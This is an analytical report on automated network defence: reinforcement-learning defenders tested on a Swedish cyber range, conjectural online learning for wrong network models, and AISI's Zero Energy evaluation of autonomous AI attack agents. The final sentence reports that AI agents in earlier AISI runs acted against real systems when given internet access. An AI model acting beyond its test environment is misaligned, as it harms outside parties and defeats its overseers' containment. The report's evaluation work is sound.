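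The automated attack tool had two settings. On "Guided", it ignored every machine off the fastest path to the payroll server. On "Exploratory", it picked its targets more randomly and had more actions available. Before each episode, the experimenters randomly chose the attacker's setting, whether the simulated users were active, and which of three machines to switch off.

A defender could wait, shut a machine down, or block a machine's traffic to and from the other subnets. It had no command to undo a shutdown or a block. The four automated defenders were:

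- No action, which always waits.
- The heuristic, which applies a defence to any machine that shows a sign of attack.
- The clean-trained policy, which learned in a simulator where every report of an attack was accurate.
- The noise-trained policy, which learned in the same simulator with 1 per cent false alerts and 1 per cent missed ones.

### Translating alerts into the simulator's vocabulary

In the simulator, a policy receives the attacker's actions in a fixed vocabulary of 49 attack steps and nine types of object, such as machines, user accounts and connections. A real network produces log entries instead. Monitoring software on the range checked these entries against hundreds of rules and raised an alert when an entry matched. The researchers therefore needed a program to translate alerts into the simulator's terms.

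If an alert reports a connection attempt, for example, the program searches it for an address, username or machine name that is in its inventory. If both ends of the connection are in the same subnet, the program records an attempted connection on the object that represents traffic within that subnet. Otherwise, it records the attempt on the link between the machine and the rest of the network. The policy receives only this record and how the object relates to others, not the original alert.

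Nyberg and colleagues wrote the translation rules by hand, after running the attack tool and the simulated users on the network for a week. Only 11 of the 49 attack steps have rules. They preferred false alarms to missed attacks, so they mapped most alerts they saw to an attack step, even if ordinary activity had caused them.

The transfer was zero-shot for the policies but not for the whole system, because the researchers had fitted the translation to the same network, attack tool and users that appeared in the test. They acknowledge that this introduces some bias. On a network with different software, someone would have to recheck the translation rules and probably write new ones. Translation can fail even when the agent stays the same, as in the test by Barbieri and colleagues, where a change of log format lowered one agent's score.

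Hicks and colleagues divide the difference between simulator and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap covers the machines, users and attackers, and the modelling gap covers how developers turn network activity into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Moving to a range with real operating systems reduces the virtualisation gap but exposes the modelling gap, because the range requires interpreting logs and the simulator did not.

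### What a mistake costs

An outside party rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. According to the experiment's data record, *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* (2026), the defender's cost for each minute is

(confidentiality + integrity of every compromised machine) + (availability of every machine shut down) + ½ × (availability of every machine blocked)

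An office computer has ratings of 2, 5 and 5. The defender loses 7 points a minute while an intruder controls it, 5 while it is shut down and 2.5 while it is blocked. Suppose a real alert means that the computer will stay compromised for the rest of the episode unless the defender acts. Blocking is then worthwhile if the alert has more than a 36 per cent chance of being real (2.5 / 7), and shutting down is worthwhile above 71 per cent (5 / 7). The file server has ratings of 2, 2 and 4, so the defender loses as many points from a shutdown as from a compromise, and shutting it down is worthwhile only if this also protects other machines.

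The defender loses many points for mistakes because it can't reverse them. If it shuts down one office computer ten minutes into an episode, it loses 550 points by the end.

The experimenters took the attack cost from the attack tool's own log, counting a machine as compromised once the tool had run a command there with administrator rights. The monitoring program also kept a score during each episode, but it counted false alerts as real attacks, and according to the data record, that score should not be relied on.

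### The scores

The table gives the mean results with simulated users present. The return is the sum of the two costs, with a minus sign.

| Defender | "Guided": return | Attack cost | Defence cost | "Exploratory": return | Attack cost | Defence cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | −2883 | 2883 | 0 | −10875 | 10875 | 0 |
| People | −2956 | 2141 | 815 | −2875 | 1806 | 1069 |
| Noise-trained policy | −5812 | 1655 | 4157 | −8597 | 3032 | 5565 |
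| Heuristic | −9525 | 1479 | 8046 | −12157 | 2050 | 10107 |
| Clean-trained policy | −13205 | 1435 | 11770 | −14270 | 1815 | 12456 |

Against "Guided", all three active automated defenders did worse than no action. They reduced the damage from the attack, but their defence costs were greater than that reduction. The clean-trained policy's defence cost was equivalent to keeping about 20 office computers switched off for the full two hours, compared with seven for the noise-trained policy and between one and two for the human defenders.

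Only the noise-trained policy had a higher total return than the heuristic, although Nyberg and colleagues' abstract describes the reinforcement learning agents as more efficient overall. The clean-trained policy scored below the heuristic against both attacker settings, with and without users. It had the lowest attack cost of the automated defenders in all four cases, so it was good at stopping the intruder, but it disrupted the network too much.

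The noise-trained policy clearly outperformed the heuristic against "Guided", where its returns varied little between episodes. Its lead over no action against "Exploratory" is less certain. With users present, it led by only 2,278 points, and its returns had a standard deviation of 4,745 because the attacker reached the office computers in some episodes. With seven or eight episodes for this combination, the standard error of its mean return is about 1,700 points.

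The data record lists only one trained version of each policy. Another training run might have produced a better clean-trained policy or a worse noise-trained one, so the difference in their scores could come partly or entirely from luck rather than from the training noise.

The human results also come from very little data, with one score for each of five people experienced in log analysis. Three faced "Guided" and scored −2372, −2999 and −3497, so only one beat the no-action average. The two who faced "Exploratory" scored −2617 and −3133, far better than any automated defender's average. However, they worked from the monitoring system's dashboard, not the translated records, so part of their advantage may come from better information rather than better decisions. The experimenters could have separated the two by showing people only the translated records.

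### How false alerts reduced performance

To measure false alerts, Nyberg and colleagues ran the network with no attacker and no defender, so every recorded attack step was an error. Without users, each attack step had an average 1.7 per cent chance of being falsely reported in each time step; with users, the chance was 3.3 per cent. The noise-trained policy had learned with a false alert rate of 1 per cent, and the clean-trained policy with a rate of zero.

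Over the 240 time steps of a two-hour episode, a given attack step would produce an average of 2.4 false reports at the training rate of 1 per cent, and about eight at 3.3 per cent. The clean-trained policy was trained without false reports, so its training gave it no incentive to wait for a second sign before shutting a machine down. It waited 85 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the heuristic and 94 per cent for the noise-trained policy.

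Simulated users made the defenders' results much worse against "Guided". Nyberg and colleagues report that returns fell by 80 per cent for the noise-trained policy, 101 per cent for the heuristic and 109 per cent for the clean-trained policy. A fall of 100 per cent means that the return became twice as negative. When the defender took no action, the return hardly changed (−2904 without users and −2883 with them), so the falls came from the way the defenders responded, not from a more damaging attack.

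Most of the increase was in defence cost. The noise-trained policy's defence cost rose from 1541 to 4157, while its attack cost stayed almost the same. For the heuristic and the clean-trained policy, the attack cost rose too. The researchers suggest that the attacker gained time while these defenders dealt with false alerts, since a defender can take only one action per time step.

When the attack tool used the "Exploratory" setting, simulated users reduced the defenders' returns by only 5 to 14 per cent. In this setting, the tool keeps scanning the office computers even when it can't take them over, so the defenders were already receiving many alerts about those machines before the simulated users added more.

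An earlier simulation had given more encouraging results. In *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, Nyberg and Johnson (2023) trained defenders with 15 combinations of false-alert and missed-alert rates. The learned policies outperformed heuristics, including a "tripwire" rule much like the heuristic used on the range. But they trained a separate policy for each combination and tested it at the same rates, whereas the false-alert rate on the range was more than three times the noise-trained policy's training rate.

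False alerts may also have been distributed differently in the simulator than on the real machines. In the 2023 simulator, every attack step had the same probability of a false alert. Real false alerts probably cluster around particular machines and activities, such as the administrator's remote sessions. Nyberg and colleagues didn't test a policy trained at a rate of 3.3 per cent, so it isn't clear how much of the loss a more accurate rate would have prevented.

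### How the cost weights change the ranking

The ranking also depends on how the owner weighs a compromised machine against an unavailable one. Suppose the owner multiplies every attack cost by w and leaves the defence costs alone. With users present, the noise-trained policy breaks even with no action against "Guided" when

w × 1655 + 4157 = w × 2883

so w = 4157 / (2883 − 1655) = 3.4. Attack damage would have to count 3.4 times as much as it does in the experiment before the policy was worth using. Against "Exploratory", the break-even weight is 5565 / (10875 − 3032) = 0.71, so the policy would still be worthwhile if attack damage counted for somewhat less. The same calculation for the other defenders gives these break-even weights:

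| Defender | "Guided", no users | "Guided", users | "Exploratory", no users | "Exploratory", users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 1.10 | not tested | 0.12 |
| Noise-trained policy | 1.25 | 3.39 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Heuristic | 1.92 | 5.73 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Clean-trained policy | 2.63 | 8.13 | 1.14 | 1.37 |

These weights come from the published mean costs. Nyberg and colleagues also give a weighting formula, but the formula applies the weight to one cost and their explanation applies it to the other. They estimate that attack costs would need to be roughly 30 per cent higher for any defender to be worthwhile against "Guided". That is a weight of about 1.3, which is close to the noise-trained policy's 1.25 without users but far below its 3.39 with users.

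A high enough weight also changes which automated defender is best. Against "Exploratory" with users, doing nothing is best below a weight of 0.71, the noise-trained policy is best from there to about 4.6, the heuristic from 4.6 to about 10, and the clean-trained policy above that. The last threshold is very uncertain because the attack costs of the heuristic and the clean-trained policy differ by less than they vary between episodes. Still, an organisation that considers a breach five times as serious as these ratings imply could reasonably prefer the simple heuristic to either learned policy.

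A network owner doesn't know which attacker will come, or when. With the original weights and users present, the noise-trained policy scores 2,929 points worse than taking no action in a "Guided" episode and 2,278 points better in an "Exploratory" one. At least 56 per cent of attacks would have to be "Exploratory" for the policy to do as well on average as taking no action.

That calculation also assumes that every two-hour period contains an attack. A deployed defender would spend most of its time on a network that nobody is attacking, where every shutdown is a mistake. CAGE Challenge 2 included an inactive attacker to test this, but the Swedish experiment has no scores for its defenders without an attack. With false alerts at 3.3 per cent, the defence cost during periods without an attack could easily determine whether the policy is worth running.

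### Switching off three machines

To test whether the policies could cope with a change in the network, the experimenters switched off some of three machines (a certificate server, a time server and a print server) before an episode. The changes had no significant effect on any defender's return.

This result is weak evidence about new topologies. None of the three machines was on the "Guided" attacker's path, so removing them left that attack almost unchanged. The network kept its subnets, firewall and software, and gained no machines. The researchers had also built the training simulations from models of this same network, with variations in its layout. The test therefore shows that the policies keep working when a few unimportant machines are removed, which a policy with fixed inputs might not do.

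The number of episodes was small too. Three machines that could each be on or off, two attacker settings, and the presence or absence of users give 32 combinations. Each defender had about 30 episodes, or roughly one per combination. The choice of attacker had a large enough effect to be visible anyway, but a moderate effect of topology could have gone unnoticed.

Simulation provides better evidence that this kind of policy can generalise. In *Vejde*, Nyberg and Johnson (2025) tested the framework behind the policies on eight kinds of decision problem, with ten versions of each. On versions they hadn't trained on, the policies' average scores were close to those of policies trained specifically for those versions. Repeating that test on running machines would require several different networks. Nyberg and colleagues had only one, which they give as a reason for training in a simulator.

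### Unplanned differences between simulator and range

Another difference, besides false alerts, was that a defender could shut the attacker out completely in the simulator but not on the range. The researchers had intended this to be possible on the range too, but by mistake the machine where the attacker started had no monitoring software, and nobody noticed during the evaluation. The defenders couldn't see or control that machine, so the attack tool could keep scanning the network from it even after they had protected everything else.

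A second mistake kept the defenders from ever receiving the signal that somebody was trying to connect to other subnets. In effect, they missed this type of attack step 100 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent during the noise-trained policy's training. Commands also failed occasionally, for instance because the monitoring system's queue was full. The experimenters penalised the defender from the moment it sent a command, so it could be penalised for a shutdown that never happened.

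All of these faults could have lowered the policies' scores, and the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Nyberg and colleagues also don't report the same policies' simulator returns alongside their range returns, so readers can't calculate how much performance the policies lost when moved to the range, or correlate simulated and real scores as robotics researchers have done.

The researchers found and fixed some other faults. The first version of the blocking command also cut a machine off from the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer see what happened there. The simulated users kept restarting computers that the defender had shut down. The researchers removed their ability to switch machines on, although they note that real employees might do the same. The data record marks the episodes with these faults so that others can exclude them.

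A more serious fault made the attack tool almost harmless for several rounds. Only the learned policies and the heuristic were running at the time, and the researchers thought the defenders were blocking the attack. They discovered the problem when they compared the results with those from taking no action, which also scored very well. Without this comparison, they could have published results that credited the defenders for a broken attack. From then on, they started each day with an episode without an active defender to check that the attack worked.

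Other groups can check the analysis but can't easily repeat the experiment, because the network and the attack tool are not public. Nyberg and colleagues have released the logs, the simulator and the translation program, and *Meta Attack Language (MAL) Simulator Extension for the Vejde Library* (2026) includes the code that trained the defenders.

### Earlier tests on small networks

Nyberg and colleagues review earlier experiments on running machines, which were much smaller and measured something different. In *Reinforcement Learning in action* (2026), defenders trained and worked on an emulated industrial network, which Nyberg and colleagues describe as four machines and a measurement system. The defenders could take 13 types of action, and the network had no users apart from the attacker. *Automated APT Defense Using Reinforcement Learning and Attack Graph Risk-based Situation Awareness*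 (Le, Epiphaniou and colleagues, 2024) used five machines. Its defender observed a fixed list of the attack steps completed so far and the defences already in place.

In *A Model-Free Approach to Intrusion Response Systems*, Hughes, McLaughlin and Sezer (2022) used four machines and summarised the network with totals, such as the number of alerts. This summary has the same length for a network of any size, but it doesn't show which machine raised the alerts. The defender's choice of actions was still tied to the original machines.

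In *DeepStage* (2026), a more recent example outside that review, Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert trained and tested a defender on six virtual machines and report that it countered 84.7 per cent of attacks. The defender's reward subtracts a penalty for each action, which typically shrinks as the attack progresses so that the defender can respond more forcefully. A success rate alone doesn't show how large those penalties were. In the Swedish experiment, the clean-trained policy prevented 83 per cent of the attack cost against "Exploratory" with users present, yet had the worst return of all.

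These defenders trained on the same machines they later defended. Their results show that reinforcement learning can work with real software and real delays, but they don't measure transfer from a simulator.

Du and Kiekintveld also trained directly on their emulated network, but included simulated users. They ran eight copies of the eight-machine network in parallel for three days, which allowed at most about 415,000 steps. Against a cautious attacker, their defender's average return was −48, compared with −138 for an expert-inspired heuristic and −178 for no action. Against a bolder attacker, the returns were −38, −88 and −285, respectively.

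Du and Kiekintveld's defender therefore did better than taking no action when users were present, which no automated defender managed against "Guided" on the Swedish range. Training alongside the users may have helped by exposing the defender to the false alerts they cause. But the network, attackers and costs also differed, so the comparison can't show that training on the target made the difference. They also didn't test their defender against unfamiliar types of attacker.

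*Reinforcement Learning for Automated Security* describes another approach, which Nyberg and colleagues' review does not cover. Its framework builds a simulator from measurements of running machines in an emulated copy of the target network, trains defenders in the simulator, and then evaluates them on the emulated copy.

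## Defenders that correct a wrong model of the network while running

The defenders described so far did not change their policy after training. A defender can instead start with a model of the network that may be wrong, revise it as alerts arrive, and plan each action from the revised model. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024) call their version of this approach conjectural online learning (COL) in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*. Hammar's thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), presents COL as a way to drop the assumption, made in four earlier papers, that a defender can obtain a perfect model.

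Hammar and colleagues illustrate the danger of a wrong model with NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Security researchers first mistook it for ransomware, so many organisations responded as they would to extortion. Its purpose was destruction, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

### The candidate models

In COL's model, a defender protects a group of servers. At each step it can wait or recover all of them, while the attacker can wait or try to take one more. The defender sees only alerts, which ordinary clients also trigger, and not the number of servers the attacker holds. In the experiments, waiting while the attacker holds s servers brings a penalty of s^1.25, or about 5.7 per step for four servers. Recovery brings a penalty of 1 if the attacker holds no servers and a reward of 1 otherwise.

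The defender is unsure of some part of the model, such as the number of clients or the chance that an attack succeeds. It starts with a set of candidate models and a probability for each. The set is misspecified if it doesn't contain the true model. One experiment used two candidates for the alert rates, here called the quiet model and the noisy model:

| Alert | Clients, quiet model | Attacker, quiet model | Clients, noisy model | Attacker, noisy model |
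|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Medium priority | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| High priority | 5% | 30% | 30% | 80% |

### Updating the probabilities

After each observation, the defender applies Bayes' rule:

new probability of a model = (old probability × probability of the observation under that model) / (sum of the same product over all models)

Suppose the defender watches traffic that it knows comes from clients, and notes only whether there is an alert. The alert rate is 15 per cent under the quiet model and 60 per cent under the noisy one. The defender starts by giving each model a probability of 50 per cent. If the first observation is "no alert", the noisy model's probability becomes 0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 32 per cent. Five observations might go as follows:

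| Observation | Probability of the noisy model |
|---|---|
| No alert | 32% |
| Alert | 65% |
| Alert | 88% |
| No alert | 78% |
| Alert | 93% |

In practice the defender doesn't know whether an attack is under way, so it keeps a second set of probabilities for the number of servers the attacker holds. It uses these when calculating how likely an observation was under each model.

The rule assumes that every candidate starts with a probability above zero, because a model that starts at zero stays there. It also assumes that each observation that can occur has a probability above zero under at least one candidate. Otherwise, the rule would divide zero by zero.

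### Choosing an action

The defender then draws one model at random according to the updated probabilities and plans as if it were correct. It predicts the attacker's moves and calculates the expected cost of its own possible actions over the next few steps, assuming it will follow a simple base policy after that. In most of the simulations, the base policy recovers the servers once the chance of a compromise reaches 75 per cent. The defender takes the first action of the plan with the lowest expected cost, then repeats the whole calculation at the next step. This planning method is called rollout, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps considered.

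The choice of model can change the defender's action. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the attacker controls its only server, and an alert arrives. With the attacker's rates in the table for a compromised server, the alert raises that chance to 50 per cent under the quiet model but only 27 per cent under the noisy one. For the present step alone, the expected loss under the quiet model is 0 for recovery and 0.5 for waiting, so the defender recovers the server. Under the noisy model, it is 0.45 for recovery and 0.27 for waiting, so the defender waits.

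### When no candidate is right

If the true model is not among the candidates, the probabilities move towards the candidate that fits the observations best, so a probability close to 1 shows only that a candidate fits better than the others. Hammar and colleagues measure fit by the average of ln(true probability of an observation / the candidate's probability of it), where a lower value is better. If clients trigger alerts 30 per cent of the time, the average is 0.07 for the quiet model and 0.18 for the noisy one. After 100 observations with 30 alerts, a defender that began with even odds would favour the quiet model by about 71,000 to 1, even though the real alert rate is twice what that model predicts.

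The attacker's model may be wrong too. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy, but the standard version assumes that both players know the game. Esponda and Pouzo relaxed this assumption in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014). In the variant that Hammar and colleagues use, each player's policy is the best response according to its own model and limited look-ahead. Each player's model is the one in its candidate set that best fits the observations the two policies produce, and the pattern of play is stable. Both players can therefore be wrong about the network and still see nothing that would make them change their models or policies.

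Hammar and colleagues prove that the probabilities concentrate on the best-fitting candidates in the long run if the network stops changing and the models meet some continuity conditions. They give no limit on how long this takes. They also prove that if play settles, it settles into a Berk-Nash equilibrium. But play may never settle, and their one-server example can have several equilibria or none.

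Their guarantees about cost are weaker. According to the defender's own model, planning ahead never does worse than the base policy. If that model also predicts the game correctly over the ℓ steps of the look-ahead, then

distance from the lowest possible cost ≤ 2γ^ℓ / (1 − γ) × the base policy's distance from it

Most of the simulations use γ = 0.99 and ℓ = 1, which makes the multiplier 198, so the bound allows a result far worse than the base policy's. The multiplier falls below 1 only when the defender looks at least 528 steps ahead. The proofs do not limit the real cost when every candidate is wrong. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which adds this kind of probability tracking to language models, likewise states that none of its guarantees hold when the model is outright wrong.

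### Tests of conjectural online learning

Hammar and colleagues collected about 100,000 alert measurements from a digital twin (an emulated copy of a target network) with 64 virtual servers, and used them to simulate a network of ten servers. When the defender had to decide whether the attacker planned one or two steps ahead, its probabilities settled on the right answer after five steps. Deciding whether there were 9 or 12 clients took 18 steps. When the number of clients changed at every step, the probabilities never settled. The defender performed worse as its model moved further from the truth.

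In another simulation, the defender's set of candidate models did not include the true one. Every attack succeeded, but the highest success rate the defender considered was 80 per cent. The probabilities shifted to the best-fitting candidates, as the theory predicts. The researchers report how long the probabilities took to settle in this test, but not how much the wrong model worsened the defender's performance.

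A larger candidate set is more likely to contain something close to the truth, but it slows the defender down. COL took 6.7 minutes to converge with two candidates for the attacker's look-ahead and one for the network, and 195 minutes with four look-ahead candidates and 192 network candidates. Fictitious play, an older method for finding equilibria, took about 4,800 minutes. The researchers caution that this time isn't directly comparable with COL's, because the two methods look for different solutions and make different assumptions.

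A test on the digital twin compared COL with two defenders that don't adapt, both fixed rules in Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program. One rule blocked the source of any high-priority alert, and the other blocked the source of any medium-priority alert. The alert rates switched from the quiet model to the noisy one at step 50. By the rates in the table, the high-priority rule would block 5 per cent of client traffic and 30 per cent of attacker traffic before the switch, rising to 30 per cent of client traffic and 80 per cent of attacker traffic after it. COL and the high-priority rule blocked the least client traffic, while COL and the medium-priority rule blocked the most attacker traffic.

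COL therefore did well on both measures, but its two candidates were exactly the two conditions that occurred. The test shows that the defender can switch between known alternatives, but how it would handle alert rates outside those two candidates remains untested.

### Planning again after a known change

*Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) focuses on speed. Before deployment, its method groups similar beliefs about the network's state and computes a base policy for the groups. While running, the method tracks the state from alerts and uses the base policy to plan ahead. When the network changes, someone has to update the model but doesn't have to recompute the base policy.

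The grouping adds an error of at most ε / (1 − γ) to the estimated cost, where ε is the largest difference in optimal cost between two beliefs in the same group. With γ = 0.99 and a difference of 0.1, the error can be as large as 10. The error disappears as the groups become finer, if the method keeps every state separate. The bound applies to the gap between the method's estimate and the optimal cost in the model, so it doesn't cover differences between the model and the network.

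The researchers measured alerts on eight virtual servers over 24,386 steps of 30 seconds, then tested the method there. Partway through one test, they started background programs that changed the alert rates. They also ran the method for 100 steps on CAGE Challenge 2 against the B-line attacker, and made every decoy useless from step 20. The table gives average costs, where lower is better. In the CAGE tests, all the defenders estimated the state in the same way.

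| Defender | Virtual servers, no change | Virtual servers, with change | CAGE 2, no change | CAGE 2, with change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead with an updated model | 20.12 | 20.92 | 13.23 | 37.89 |
| Base policy alone | 106.00 | 114.48 | 15.19 | 61.72 |
| PPO | 19.71 | 49.71 | 119 | 326 |
| CardiffUni, the competition winner | not tested | not tested | 13.31 | 56.45 |
| Recovery every fifth step | 168.09 | 168.09 | not tested | not tested |

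On the virtual servers, the change hardly affected the look-ahead defender, while PPO's losses more than doubled. On CAGE Challenge 2, the look-ahead defender's losses almost tripled, partly because the network is harder to defend without decoys, but it still lost a third less than CardiffUni. The PPO baseline on CAGE Challenge 2 is weak, since Multi-Ensemble, which Wolk and colleagues also trained with PPO, lost only 11.5 points to the same attacker on the unchanged network.

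The comparison also favours the look-ahead defender because somebody has updated its model to match the change, while the fixed policies have no such help. The defender's score depended on how thoroughly it planned. With the shortest look-ahead, which took a hundredth of a second per decision, it scored 58.23 on the changed CAGE network, slightly worse than CardiffUni. It took about 15 seconds per decision to achieve the score of 37.89.

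### How much a modelling error matters

The 2025 study left sensitivity to a wrong model for future work. Hammar (2026) takes up the question in *CSLE*. The platform in that paper trains policies in a simulator fitted to a digital twin and then tests them in the twin, as does the framework in *Reinforcement Learning for Automated Security*. The developer can repeat the cycle when the target changes. Hammar proves a version of the simulation lemma for this setting but calls the bound conservative.

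Hammar therefore also tested how errors in the simulator affect the policies trained in it. The parameter that controls the chance of a successful attack was 0.01 in the twin, and Hammar trained policies in simulators with other values. Small errors noticeably changed the performance that the simulator predicted, but the resulting policies did almost equally well in the twin. A wrong model can mispredict a policy's score and still produce a good policy, because an error affects the policy only if it changes which action looks best. The experiment varied only one parameter in one task, so larger errors, or errors in the model's structure, could do more harm.

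*Gather or Act?* (2026) reports a similar tolerance in agents that must decide whether to collect more evidence before a deadline. Training labels based on moderately wrong probabilities did no measurable harm across all decisions, but labels based on a single assumed cause did significantly worse by one of the study's two scoring methods. COL also acts on one model at a time, although it draws a new one at each step.

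### Slow evidence and misleading alerts

An intruder can do damage while the defender is still learning. COL needed 18 steps to settle on the number of clients, which would take nine minutes at 30 seconds per step. In that time, an attacker who took one server per step could hold all ten if the defender never recovered any. Old evidence can slow the defender further. In the example with two alert rates, after 100 observations from the quiet network, 15 of them alerts, the defender would need about 80 observations from the noisy network to consider the two networks equally likely again.

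The researchers argue that retraining is slower. On the virtual servers, the 2025 method adapted in 19 seconds, while retraining with PPO took more than 30 minutes. But the 19 seconds don't include the time needed to notice the change, collect new data and update the model.

The attacker also influences the evidence from which the defender learns. In the table of alert rates, the attacker's traffic under the quiet model has the same pattern as client traffic under the noisy one (40, 30 and 30 per cent). The defender therefore couldn't distinguish an attacker on a quiet network from a client on a noisy one using alerts from a single source, however many it collected. If it wrongly settled on the noisy model, it would treat an attack as normal traffic.

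Hammar and colleagues' theory partly allows for a clever opponent by assuming that the attacker sees all the alerts and knows the defender's conjectures. But in the theory's basic model, the alerts depend only on the clients and the number of compromised servers, so an attacker can't produce misleading alerts in any other way. On the digital twin, the attacker attacked at every step and never responded to the defender. The 2025 method assumes a fixed attacker, and the 2025 paper describes handling an adaptive attacker as an open challenge.

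*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) adds a check by replaying the suspected attack in a digital twin before the defender responds. This could expose some wrong explanations of the alerts, but it needs an accurate copy of the network and takes more time. Help Net Security's article *Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations* describes a system that advises human operators. In it, Hammar calls completely autonomous incident response unrealistic in the next few years because networks, attacks and regulations differ so much.

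## Language model agents on government test networks: the UK's Zero Energy range

The defenders in the earlier cases learned in a simulator or on an emulated network, so researchers could in principle compare their scores there with their scores on the target network. Researchers can't make that comparison for a general-purpose language model. Its developer trains it on text, code and many kinds of task, and outsiders don't know how much of that resembles a company's network. Without a score from the training environments, nobody can calculate the model's generalisation gap. An evaluator can only run the model on a test network and estimate from its score how it would perform on others.

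A language model reads the text that machines return and writes commands, so it needs no fixed list of inputs and can run on a network of any size. As with the graph-based defenders, this doesn't guarantee that it will perform well on a new network.

The best-known tests of this kind measure how well agents attack networks, so underrating an agent is more dangerous than overrating it, because a government that does so may leave organisations unprepared. Overrating is the more dangerous error when testing defensive agents, since a network owner may then install one that harms the network.

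### The December 2026 result

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models before and after release. On 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers three OpenAI models, which worked without human help.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the range and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. The range's defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated protection software on individual machines.

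AISI describes the earlier ranges as simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses for the model to work through and no active defenders or defensive tools. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and a model had to find its own way in because the builders hadn't planted one.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
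| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Press coverage often gave a time shorter than the median. The headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) refers to the model's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took almost three times as long.

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out is reasonable but may introduce some bias, because slow runs are more likely to be interrupted by a fault and may also be the most likely to fail. Counting it as a failure would lower the success rate only slightly, to 11 out of 12, or 92 per cent.

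Zero Energy was new, and the two Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it, so they also can't have memorised the network the way the CAGE Challenge 2 defenders did.

### What the caveats do to the score

AISI published a long list of caveats with the result, each of which could make the score too high or too low as a guide to how often the same model would reach the same kind of goal in a real organisation. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI's summary that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That summary describes the models' abilities, and a real company could still be harder to break into than Zero Energy.

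A success rate of 100 per cent can't be an underestimate, so anything that held the models back matters mainly for GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero, the time and cost of each run, and performance on networks harder than this one.

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse or limit help with hacking, so the score overstates what a member of the public could do with the released model. Switching them off is the right choice for measuring the model's abilities, since somebody might get around the safeguards, and OpenAI gives approved security users a more permissive version. The test provides no evidence about how well the safeguards work.

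Automated software protected individual machines, but no person or AI system investigated alerts and acted on them. The score therefore overstates how well the agents would do against an organisation with a competent security team. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted almost 16 hours, which would give such a team time to notice something. AISI had known about this weakness in its tests for a while. Ghanem (2025) wrote in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved from public hacking puzzles to purpose-built ranges partly because the puzzles represented defensive monitoring poorly.

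Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0 and 55 per cent when an automated defender changed the network's rules during the attack. The defender stopped every attack in several military-style configurations but apparently missed about half of the attacks in others. Alias Robotics is promoting its own defender, and the attackers and networks differed from AISI's, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for Zero Energy.

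The effect of responders also varied in the Swedish experiment. The five human defenders reduced the mean attack cost by 83 per cent against "Exploratory" but by only 26 per cent against "Guided". An attacker's success rate doesn't account for the harm a defence does to the organisation, so a defender could reduce the rate to zero by disconnecting everybody.

AISI disabled some built-in Windows protections because they didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. As a result, the score overstates how well an agent would do against an organisation that uses those protections and installs updates promptly, but this makes little difference for an organisation that does neither. The disabled protections are an example of what Hicks and colleagues call the virtualisation gap, which affects attackers'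 scores as well as defenders'.

Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no real users. It runs entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud services, which AISI acknowledges is unusual today. It also has none of the forgotten old systems that build up in a real organisation. It is unclear whether these differences make it easier or harder to attack than a real network. A larger, messier network gives an attacker more ways in but also more to search. Cloud services would bring different protections and weaknesses. Real users might notice an intruder, or their ordinary activity might hide one, as the simulated users' activity did to some extent on the Swedish range.

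A run counted as solved if the model gained control over one specified part of the network. As an estimate of the chance of serious harm, the score is too high, because the models didn't have to stay undetected, keep their access or damage anything. But many real attackers would settle for less, such as one employee's files, so the test may have been harder than what they would need to do. A running attack cost, like the one in the Swedish experiment, would be more informative.

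A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had planned, though no login details. According to Thesis9, AISI says the models effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold. The score is therefore too high as a measure of breaking in from outside, but it is a fairer measure of what happens after a break-in. Real networks also contain configuration mistakes, but a score that depends on one particular mistake is a poor guide to performance on networks without it.

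AISI says that larger token budgets, better scaffolding or a person steering the model could all improve the results, so in this respect the scores understate what the models can do. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and scaffolding is the software that lets it run commands and keep track of a long task. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. On the earlier ranges, AISI gave models 100 million tokens per run, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit.

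The agents had no internet access, which probably made the task harder as well. AISI had given agents internet access in earlier tests to match the tools of a real attacker. It tightened the controls after agents in a few runs acted against real systems (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

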